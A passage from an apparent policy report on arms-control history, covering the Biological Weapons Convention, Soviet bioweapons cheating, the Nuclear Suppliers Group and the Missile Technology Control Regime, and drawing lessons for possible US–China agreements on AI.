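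In an introductory note on the convention for the United Nations, Tuzmukhamedov (2021) cites the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who assumed that the drafters meant to cover groups and individuals as well as states. The Security Council settled the question in 2004 with Resolution 1540.

Article IV extends the convention's prohibitions to private people through domestic law. Each party must follow its own constitutional processes to take any measures needed to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory or anywhere under its control. The article sets no deadline and assigns nobody to check compliance. Britain passed a criminal statute in 1974, but the United States did so only in 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the convention.

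Under Articles V and VI, parties promise to consult one another about problems, and a party that remains dissatisfied can take its evidence to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the council for an inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

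Article X encourages parties to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power. Some governments think export controls breach Article X, while others see them as a way to carry out Article III. Parties were still arguing about this in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

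### The programme Moscow kept

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the very end of 1971, around the time of the General Assembly's vote. The programme violated the convention from the day the treaty came into force. In testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg explains that before then both countries had bred more dangerous germs by selecting the hardiest and most virulent strains. The enlarged Soviet programme added genetic engineering, as Zilinskas recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

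*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people. Most of it looked civilian. Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military facilities and nearly fifty other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

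Outsiders had one early sign of the secret Soviet weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow, but they couldn't prove it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and foreign scientists could then visit. Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been when exposed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. They estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

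The West learned the programme's full size only when two of the programme's senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. From 1991, American and British experts visited several of the sites and saw equipment that civilian work could not easily explain. The visits resulted from private pressure on Moscow, outside the convention's procedures, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US State Department has stated since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a less certain judgement by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who in 2012 called the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

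According to the same summary, the American government ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States". Many Soviet officials already believed that such a programme existed, and the campaign may have strengthened their belief that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud. If so, Moscow cheated partly because it thought Washington was cheating too, and the convention gave it no way to check. Moscow might have cheated even without this belief.

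The Soviet case is strong evidence against a mutual ban on something that is easy to hide. The Soviet Union violated a ban it had written with the United States and concealed the violation for most of two decades. Even the deaths in Sverdlovsk did not settle the matter, because they raised suspicion without proving a violation, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. An agreement that limited which AI models each government could build in secret would be open to the same kind of cheating.

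### Attempts to add inspections

In 1991 the parties set up a group of experts to examine whether verification was feasible, and its work led to negotiations on a binding protocol. According to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the protocol would have created an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 governments still disagreed widely about export controls and about how much inspectors could see on a visit.

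The Bush administration rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, and that their visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The Soviet record partly supports the first argument, because Moscow could have left its worst sites off any declaration. But the 1991 visits showed that experts who know where to look can learn a good deal from a building and its equipment. The protocol would probably have made a Soviet-style programme harder to hide, though not impossible.

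Verification then largely disappeared from the agenda until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly announced at the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". A month later the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it was worried about both countries and non-state actors seeking biological weapons, and that it wanted to use modern tools, especially AI, for verification and enforcement.

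In *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on The Trench, Jean Pascal Zanders reported finding few details. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan. When the working group met in Geneva that December, the American delegation submitted no paper on the idea. It instead held a lunchtime event at which Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses of AI, including filling in the reports that parties exchange about their laboratories, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno also said that AI might eventually support verification, but he offered no plan for it, and the closing call for effective verification measures did not mention AI. CBW Events was slightly more positive, seeing the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political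 attention.

Software of this kind could help by comparing a country's reports with its scientific papers and purchases and pointing out what doesn't match. But it can only work on information that somebody has supplied or collected, and Soviet planners would not have reported Biopreparat's real work. If software did flag a laboratory, the parties would still need a right to inspect it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* likewise argues that AI could help the parties collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

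The working group came closer to agreement in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the secretariat's estimate that 93.5 percent of the draft report was agreed or nearly agreed, including almost all of the passage on compliance and verification. That passage only sets out what future discussions of verification might cover, so adopting it would start a negotiation without establishing inspections. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if the parties fail to agree at the last session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference follows in 2027.

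### Keeping germs from terrorists

The Soviet violations reveal much less about Article III, the promise not to supply others. Moscow broke the promise not to have the weapons, but there is no good public evidence that it gave them to terrorists. A government that breaks a ban on its own weapons can still have good reason to keep them from people it doesn't control. The best-known accusation of a transfer came in 1981, when the United States charged that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins to allied governments for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, where witnesses described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists later found that many of the yellow samples were bee droppings.

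The two duties are connected in that a secret arsenal can put weapons within reach of others even if the government never means to share them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its programme left behind dangerous cultures and thousands of badly paid specialists, whom Tucker considered a serious proliferation threat.

A US–China agreement on open-weight releases would resemble Article III more than Article I. A breach would be much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, because everyone can see what a company has published.

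Very few terrorists have used biological weapons, but this does not show that the convention stopped them. The best test is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. It had trained scientists, its own laboratories and years to work. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how the sect developed its weapons. In 1990 members tried to grow the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin and sprayed the result from vehicles in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

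In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again there were no known cases of disease. Paul Keim and colleagues later analysed bacterial DNA from a sample that officials had kept, and reported in 2001 that it matched a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is normally harmless to people. The liquid also contained far too few spores for an effective weapon. Aum's chemical weapons were more effective. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

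The law did little to stop any of this. Japan had joined the convention and passed a statute to implement it in 1982, so the sect's biological work was already a crime. The statute did not deter Asahara or alert the police, who were wary of investigating a recognised religious organisation. The attacks failed because the sect had the wrong strain, grew it badly and could not spread it well. Lewis similarly explains the rarity of attacks in general by arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to deliver, and that they may infect the attacker. Aum's experience suggests that they are also harder to make than Lewis thinks.

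Law may still have helped in ways that the Aum case cannot show. A government with a working programme could have given the sect a virulent strain and explained how to dry and spray it, which is the kind of help Article III is meant to prevent. Controls on dangerous cultures also matter, and they were weak in the 1990s. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with extremist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because owning the bacteria was not itself illegal. Congress tightened the rules the following year.

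In 2001, someone mailed a few envelopes of dried anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory that did defensive research, which the convention permits. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, skill and access to good material allowed one specialist to kill people with anthrax, which a rich sect had failed to do.

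These few cases suggest that technical difficulty has protected the public more than law. Law has probably helped preserve that difficulty by keeping state expertise and the worst strains away from terrorists. Lewis expects the protection to last because AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use. If AI also made them easier to use, governments would have to rely much more on controls like those in Articles III and IV, which few terrorists have seriously tested so far.

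## How did nuclear exporters agree on common rules?

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, exposing the failure of nuclear export controls. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime* that CIRUS had no IAEA safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the agency existed. Within a year, seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, were meeting secretly in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms.

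### A gap in the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to attach IAEA safeguards to nuclear exports. In the early 1970s, a committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, worked out which goods required them. The committee's list became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). According to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (Nonpro Archive, 2023), a summary of British files, Britain worked to keep the list short, and the committee left out coolant pumps and the casks that carry spent fuel.

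Two other omissions mattered more. The list did not cover technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb. France, a major exporter, did not belong to the committee, because it had refused to sign the treaty. Two months before India's test, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) proposed that Washington talk to the other suppliers about both problems. It warned that committee members might ignore their own list if they feared that France would "undercut them" by selling the same goods without IAEA safeguards.

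India's test won the proposal high-level support. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reproduces the American records, and their editor, William Burr, also recounts the events in an article, *A Scheme of 'Control'* (2014). A State Department paper of July 1974 argued that more nuclear powers would increase the danger of war and reduce American influence, and that "even subnational groups" might threaten the United States. The threat from terrorists was therefore a small part of the case from the start.

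Kissinger, then secretary of state, reluctantly agreed to approach the other suppliers. At a staff meeting on 2 August he argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries should share the work. He did not want Americans "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He chose a small, discreet meeting of suppliers over a large public conference.

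The Soviet Union was easy to recruit. It still exported little nuclear technology and had been careful about what it did export. American officials worried mainly that it would dislike being the only communist state among American allies, and they planned to reassure Moscow that its own allies could join later. Washington made its approach in October, and by late December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, which made its attendance depend on France. Japan had not answered.

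### What France got for joining

French diplomats feared that France would seem to be joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or that the other exporters would isolate it and then treat it as a renegade. But France also had reasons to cooperate. President Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than his predecessors, and the French civilian nuclear programme depended on highly enriched uranium from the United States.

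The matter became urgent with the news that West Germany was preparing to sell Brazil a whole nuclear industry, including reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. American officials thought the sale's conditions were too loose. They wanted to raise such sales in the new group, but West Germany would not join without France. On 18 April 1975 Kissinger assured France, as it had asked, that the group would decide everything by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The seven suppliers met in London a week later.

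These terms weakened the agreement. Consensus has given every member a veto from the start, and the promise about existing contracts protected French agreements to supply reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. West Germany signed its Brazilian contract in June, before the suppliers had agreed on any rules. The rules therefore did not stop the sales that had made them urgent, and the United States had to oppose each sale separately. South Korea gave up its French plant in early 1976 under American pressure. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the Pakistani plant. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, although Brazil never built most of the reactors.

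Suppliers argued longest over how much of a buyer's nuclear industry inspectors should see. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which diplomats called "full-scope" safeguards. France was willing to require safeguards only on the exported plant and whatever it produced. The difference affected countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan, which could learn from an inspected plant and then build a second one that nobody inspected. Treaty members without nuclear weapons were unaffected because they had already accepted full-scope safeguards.

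Canada wanted suppliers to require full-scope IAEA safeguards as a condition of nuclear exports. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials thought that four of the seven governments supported this position and that two more would follow if France did. France replied that the requirement would impose the obligations of the Nonproliferation Treaty, which it had refused to sign. French officials were willing to harmonise terms so that suppliers did not compete by offering looser ones, but they did not want another CoCom. The first American paper had included full-scope safeguards in substance, but Kissinger would not risk losing France over them, and Canada gave way.

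Isabelle Anstey's *Negotiating Nuclear Control* (2018) found that West German officials suspected the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to restrict West German exports, as Nicholas Miller reports in *Aspects of the Global Nuclear Order in the 1970s* (Maddux, Lüscher and colleagues, 2019). Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this. The two superpowers agreed with little trouble. Most of the resistance came from American allies with plants to sell, and Washington could overcome it only by weakening the rules.

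### Following a sale through the guidelines

The suppliers agreed on a text in November 1975. Each government adopted it as national policy, and the IAEA published it in February 1978, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel. Later revisions made it stricter but kept the main elements.

Suppose that a company wants to export a reactor or an enrichment plant to a country without nuclear weapons. Under the text in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the company's government has roughly six things to do:

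1. It checks the control list. The trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, heavy water, and plants for enrichment and reprocessing, along with the technology for each. Equipment belongs on it if the maker designed or prepared it especially for nuclear use.
2. It obtains a formal promise from the buyer's government not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device. This rules out "peaceful" explosions, which is what India called its test. The two governments also agree on how to protect the goods from theft.
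3. It confirms that the buyer has full-scope IAEA safeguards. Until 1992 the guidelines required IAEA safeguards only on the exported goods and what came from them.
4. It sets conditions for retransfer. If the buyer passes the goods on, or exports trigger-list items made with their help, the next recipient must give the same promises. For enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and material usable in weapons, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent.
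5. It exercises "restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing. For more than thirty years members could not agree on what this meant. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011) finally set minimum criteria, among them effective export controls in the buyer's country. The buyer must also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully. Even then, the supplier of an established enrichment technology should try to deliver a plant that the buyer can run but not copy.
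6. It consults other suppliers about sensitive cases. If a buyer explodes a device or violates its IAEA safeguards, the suppliers should confer promptly, and meanwhile none of them should do anything to undermine measures that another may take.

Each exporting government makes the final decision alone, and the group has no secretariat or penalties of its own. George Vest, the American official who led much of the negotiation, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons on its own.

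### Pakistan goes shopping

The group admitted more West European and Soviet-bloc countries in 1976 and then stalled. The Nonpro Archive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023) describes a meeting that November which made little progress because the American delegates could agree to nothing until Jimmy Carter took office. Carter's officials then revived the demand for full-scope IAEA safeguards, and France threatened to leave. The group met in full in September 1977 and then not again for more than thirteen years. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but France thought more meetings would anger developing countries, and the United States shifted its effort to an international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible, later told Stewart that this had postponed the dispute indefinitely.

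Pakistan was by then buying equipment that the trigger list did not cover. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had passed on Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Centrifuge motors need inverters, which supply electricity at a chosen frequency. Inverters also have many ordinary uses in factories, so they were dual-use goods, which British officials called a "grey area".

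Britain had information by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. In 1978 it decided to control their export, although an official at the Department of Trade doubted that this would work and worried that it would harm other business. A British ban would do little if Pakistan could buy inverters elsewhere, so Britain approached other governments individually. It started with the five whose companies it believed made suitable inverters, then went to six more whose companies might be able to make them.

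Britain avoided using a suppliers' meeting for this, though it was the obvious place, partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because the Soviet Union belonged to the group. British officials considered Moscow "generally tough" on proliferation but feared it would exploit the information to draw Pakistan closer. For similar reasons, the United States had not wanted to discuss Brazil in front of Soviet delegates. The two sides could write general rules together, but they were much less willing to share intelligence about a country whose loyalty they were competing for.

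Stewart blames the long pause for much of what followed. Governments added controls on dual-use goods during the 1980s, but at different times and on different items, so Pakistan could buy wherever the rules were loosest.

### Iraq and the second set of rules

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered how large Iraq's secret nuclear programme was. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought dual-use goods and used them to make equipment that the trigger list would have stopped it from importing. The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, just after the war ended. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had already called for closer coordination among them. France was also changing its mind about staying outside the treaty, and it joined in August 1992.

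In Warsaw in April 1992, the members made full-scope IAEA safeguards a condition of new sales, seventeen years after Canada had asked for them. They exempted existing contracts and supplies essential to safety. They also adopted a second set of guidelines with its own control list of some 65 dual-use items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The list includes precision machine tools, special furnaces and vibration test equipment.

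The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) tells governments to refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a nuclear explosive, in a plant without IAEA safeguards, or with terrorists. The buyer has to state where and how it will use the goods. The guidelines exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anything made available without restrictions on sharing it further. A company could therefore take the design of a listed machine outside the rules by publishing it. The same exemption in a US–China arrangement would free every open-weight model from control on release.

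The members also agreed on a procedure for licence refusals, which the group's official history describes in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). A government that refuses a licence for a dual-use item sends the other members a denial notice. Under the no-undercut rule, no member should then approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused it.

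Denial notices address the problem of a buyer who is refused by one supplier and turns to another. In 1978, a Pakistani agent whom a British firm had turned away could try a Swiss one, and the Swiss government might never hear of the refusal. With a denial notice, the second government learns that the first refused the export and whom to ask for the reasons. A supplier that refuses a sale can therefore be more confident that its competitor won't quietly take the order.

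The rule requires members to consult but not to agree, so a member can listen to the objections and sell anyway. It also applies only after someone has been refused a licence, so it misses smugglers who never apply for one. Early notices travelled so slowly that members moved to a computerised system, which the United States now runs. A less careful exporter may even learn from a notice who wants to buy. Still, the arrangement is cheap, needs no inspectors, and gives governments something specific to complain about.

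### The Khan network

From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They got parts from European companies and workshops elsewhere, and shipped many through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

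The Nuclear Suppliers Group had written its rules for a trade in which companies in a few industrial countries sold to foreign governments. In Khan's network, Pakistan, a former customer, had become the source. Pakistan did not belong to the group, and neither did Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the network also operated. Some of the network's suppliers did work in member countries, but they evaded the rules by lying about the buyer or selling parts just below the listed specifications.

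In May 2004, at Göteborg in Sweden, the group added a catch-all control. Members must now require a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear explosive. This helps control parts that fall just below the list's thresholds, but it doesn't cover factories in countries outside the group. The Security Council had dealt with those countries a month earlier, in Resolution 1540.

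### China joins

The Göteborg meeting also admitted China. In the 1960s the Chinese government had condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a plot by the superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly, and had argued that the world might be safer if more socialist and developing countries had the bomb. China later helped Pakistan's weapons programme. Khan wrote that in the early 1980s China had supplied a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. China has not confirmed this, but the weapon drawings that Libya bought from Khan's network and handed over in 2004 included Chinese text.

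China changed its policy step by step. It joined the IAEA in 1984, when it wanted foreign reactors for its power industry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the mid-1990s, American officials found that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which hold spinning centrifuges in place. Washington threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked IAEA safeguards. The next year it issued export regulations, joined the Zangger Committee and told Washington that it would not start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, the United States brought into force an agreement that allowed American companies to sell reactors to China.

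Trade and American pressure explain the timing of these steps better than a sudden fear of proliferation. But China had also become a large nuclear exporter with a reputation to protect, and it kept most of the new rules after receiving the immediate rewards. It accepted the suppliers' guidelines almost thirty years after others had written them, even though its rivalry with the United States had not generally eased.

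Pakistan remained an exception. China had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and signed a contract for a second just before joining the group. Because Pakistan has no full-scope IAEA safeguards, China was not supposed to sign new contracts after joining. But in 2010 it emerged that China would build two more reactors there. It later built two larger ones at Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

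Beijing has argued that an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan covers these sales. The guidelines do apply the condition to later members only for agreements drawn up after they joined, and France had obtained much the same principle from Kissinger in 1975. American officials replied that China had not mentioned further reactors when it was admitted, and that it needed an exemption. The dispute remains unresolved because each member interprets the rules for itself. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they are unlikely to have supplied Pakistan's weapons directly. The sales have mostly damaged confidence that members apply the rules to their friends.

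### The exception for India

The United States undermined the same idea on a larger scale. In 2005 it agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which it hoped would become a partner against a rising China. India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the deal needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had formed in response to India's first nuclear test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, and China also had doubts. They gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group granted the exemption in September 2008.

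In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, strengthened its export controls and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. Supporters of the deal could say that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, but the National Security Archive calls it an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Other governments had joined the treaty and given up the bomb to get the trade that India now received while keeping its weapons. The exception also made it harder to object to Chinese reactors in Pakistan.

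India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, members have turned both down because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's own text is less strict, since it lists membership of such a treaty among the factors that governments "should" consider. China has been the most prominent opponent of India's application. It can defend its position on principle, but it also wants the group to treat Pakistan and India alike. Because the group decides by consensus, one objection is enough to block an applicant.

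### Russia after 2022

In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member of the group. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, and still hold it. Russia has nevertheless stayed in the group, and the consensus rule would make it hard to expel any member against its will. The NRC's *Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, part of American regulations, still lists both Russia and China.

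The members have met every year since, and in July 2023 the Nuclear Suppliers Group updated both sets of its guidelines. Apart from that, the official history mainly lists revised guides to good practice and meetings with outsiders. Technical cooperation has survived the war, but Western governments are probably less likely to tell Russian delegates what they know about Iranian or North Korean purchases. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving ammunition from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

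### Did the rules slow anyone down?

In February 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, told President Ford that he expected Taiwan to be capable of making nuclear weapons in about five years, and South Korea and Argentina in about ten, with Brazil following Argentina (quoted by Miller in Maddux and colleagues). He was also worried about South Africa, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Of these nine countries, only South Africa and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons. Miller notes that the number of states seeking them has fallen since the late 1970s, and takes this as a sign that the stronger policies of that decade worked.

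Those policies included much more than export rules. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, and Washington used that dependence to make them stop. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear rivalry mainly after civilian governments replaced their generals. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme. Few if any countries on the list stopped simply because nobody would sell to them. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews attempts to keep four countries, including Brazil and Pakistan, from making their own nuclear fuel, and is sceptical even of American pressure.

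SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* points out that foreign supplies played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, and calls all of these cases failures of export control. If determined governments needed imports, restricting imports ought to have hindered them. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a programme that stalled for lack of parts may never have become known.

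Pakistan and Iran are roughly comparable because both started from Urenco designs that Khan had taken. Pakistan obtained them in the mid-1970s, when almost no countries controlled dual-use goods, and had working centrifuges by 1978. Iran bought designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and did not run a substantial group of centrifuges until 2006. Khan's personal knowledge, Iran's war with Iraq and Iran's political choices explain some of the difference. But export controls probably also delayed Iran by years, because for most of that time the main suppliers had agreed to refuse it, and it often had to accept poor parts from middlemen.

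Iran kept looking for parts for two decades despite the exporters' rules. South Korea, by contrast, abandoned its reprocessing plant after about a year of pressure from the United States, the ally that defended it.

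## How were Russia and China drawn into missile export control?

The Soviet Union helped to write the nuclear exporters' rules in 1975. When the United States wanted similar rules for missiles eight years later, it negotiated in private with Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany, and did not invite Moscow or Beijing. The seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. Moscow and Beijing later promised to follow its rules. Russia joined in 1995, but China is still not a member.

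### Seven allies and two numbers

By the late 1970s India, Israel, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan were developing rockets, and American officials suspected that these countries might one day arm them with nuclear warheads. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) explains that the programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries, often sold for civilian use. Most of the sellers were American allies, so the United States needed their cooperation first.

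The Soviet Union was the largest exporter of complete missiles and had sold Scuds to several Arab countries. American officials said they left it out because the talks were complicated enough among friends, and that others could join later. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected Moscow to be hostile. Missile sales earned Moscow money and influence, whereas it had exported little nuclear technology when Kissinger approached it in 1974. US–Soviet relations were also much worse in 1983. China was not yet known as an exporter of ballistic missiles.

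The United States needed some 18 months to convince even the other six, all allies, that they had to control space rockets too, because a rocket that launches satellites uses almost the same technology as a long-range missile.

The central rule covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The weight was an estimate of the lightest simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was the shortest that would matter strategically in a compact region such as the Middle East. Category I includes these systems, their main parts (such as engines and guidance sets), and the factories that make them. Governments must apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests for Category I items, and they may not export the factories at all.

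Category II covers less sensitive goods such as propellants, structural materials and navigation instruments, many of which have ordinary uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it also includes missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg. Governments decide on these exports case by case.

A rocket has no single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. Imagine one that weighs 4,000 kg at launch, including 2,000 kg of fuel and an 800 kg warhead. If its exhaust leaves the engine at speed u, its final speed v is roughly

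v = u × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass once the fuel is gone)

and its greatest range is about v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². (This ignores air resistance, the pull of gravity during the climb and the curve of the Earth.) With an exhaust speed of 2,450 m/s, the rocket reaches 2,450 × ln(4,000/2,000), or about 1,700 m/s, and flies some 294 km. With a 500 kg warhead instead, it reaches 2,450 × ln(3,700/1,700), or about 1,905 m/s, and flies 370 km.

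The maker of this rocket could truthfully advertise a range just under 300 km, and the buyer could turn the rocket into a Category I missile by fitting a lighter warhead. The United States and China had almost exactly this argument over the M-11, a Chinese missile with a published range of 290 km with an 800 kg payload.

In 1993 the members extended the rules to missiles of any range or payload that a buyer intends to arm with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They added a catch-all control in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. They also have denial notices and a no-undercut rule much like those of the nuclear exporters.

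### Rocket engines for India

The Soviet Union promised to follow the MTCR guidelines in June 1990. Five months later, its space authorities agreed to sell cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, to India's space agency. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Because both must be kept extremely cold, the engines suit satellite launchers better than missiles that must stand ready to fire. Moscow considered the sale consistent with its promise, but Washington disagreed because the guidelines treat space rockets and missiles alike.

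In 1992 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations involved. It also told Russia that it could enter the market for launching foreign satellites and join the international space station only if it ended the deal. Russia's arms and space industry resisted, and nothing changed before Bush left office. The Clinton administration kept the same conditions but accepted a compromise in 1993, when Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology. That September Russia promised again to abide by the guidelines, and the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell satellite launches.

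Combining sanctions with permission to launch American satellites probably worked because the reward went to the industry that was losing the sale. Sanctions alone would have given Russian rocket makers a reason to complain to their government. Launching American satellites gave them another way to earn dollars when orders from their own state had collapsed.

Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 on unusually good terms. The United States normally expected new members to give up their offensive long-range missiles, but it made an exception for Russia and waived sanctions over Russian rocket technology transferred to Brazil. Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* lists three conditions that Moscow set in return for joining: joint settlement of export disputes among members, more opportunity to sell controlled items to other members, and a say in the rules.

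Membership did not stop Russian technology from leaking. Bowen cites reports that Russian companies kept sending engine technology to India in 1993 after the government had promised to stop. A government can break such a promise without intending to if it can't control its companies. In late 1995 officials in Jordan intercepted guidance parts from Russian submarine missiles on their way to Iraq, and in 1997 it emerged that plans and components for a missile with a 2,000 km range had gone to Iran. The Russian government denied any part in this, and American investigators concluded that smugglers had taken the parts found in Jordan.

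### What China promised

China entered the ballistic missile market just as the MTCR was formed. In March 1988 American officials discovered that it had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about thirty DF-3 missiles with a range of 2,650 km. Medeiros (2002), who interviewed officials on both sides, gives the fullest account in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*. The sale reportedly earned a company run by the Chinese army close to $3 billion for missiles the army was about to retire. It also helped persuade Saudi Arabia to switch diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. NTI credits the international uproar over the sale with strengthening the MTCR.

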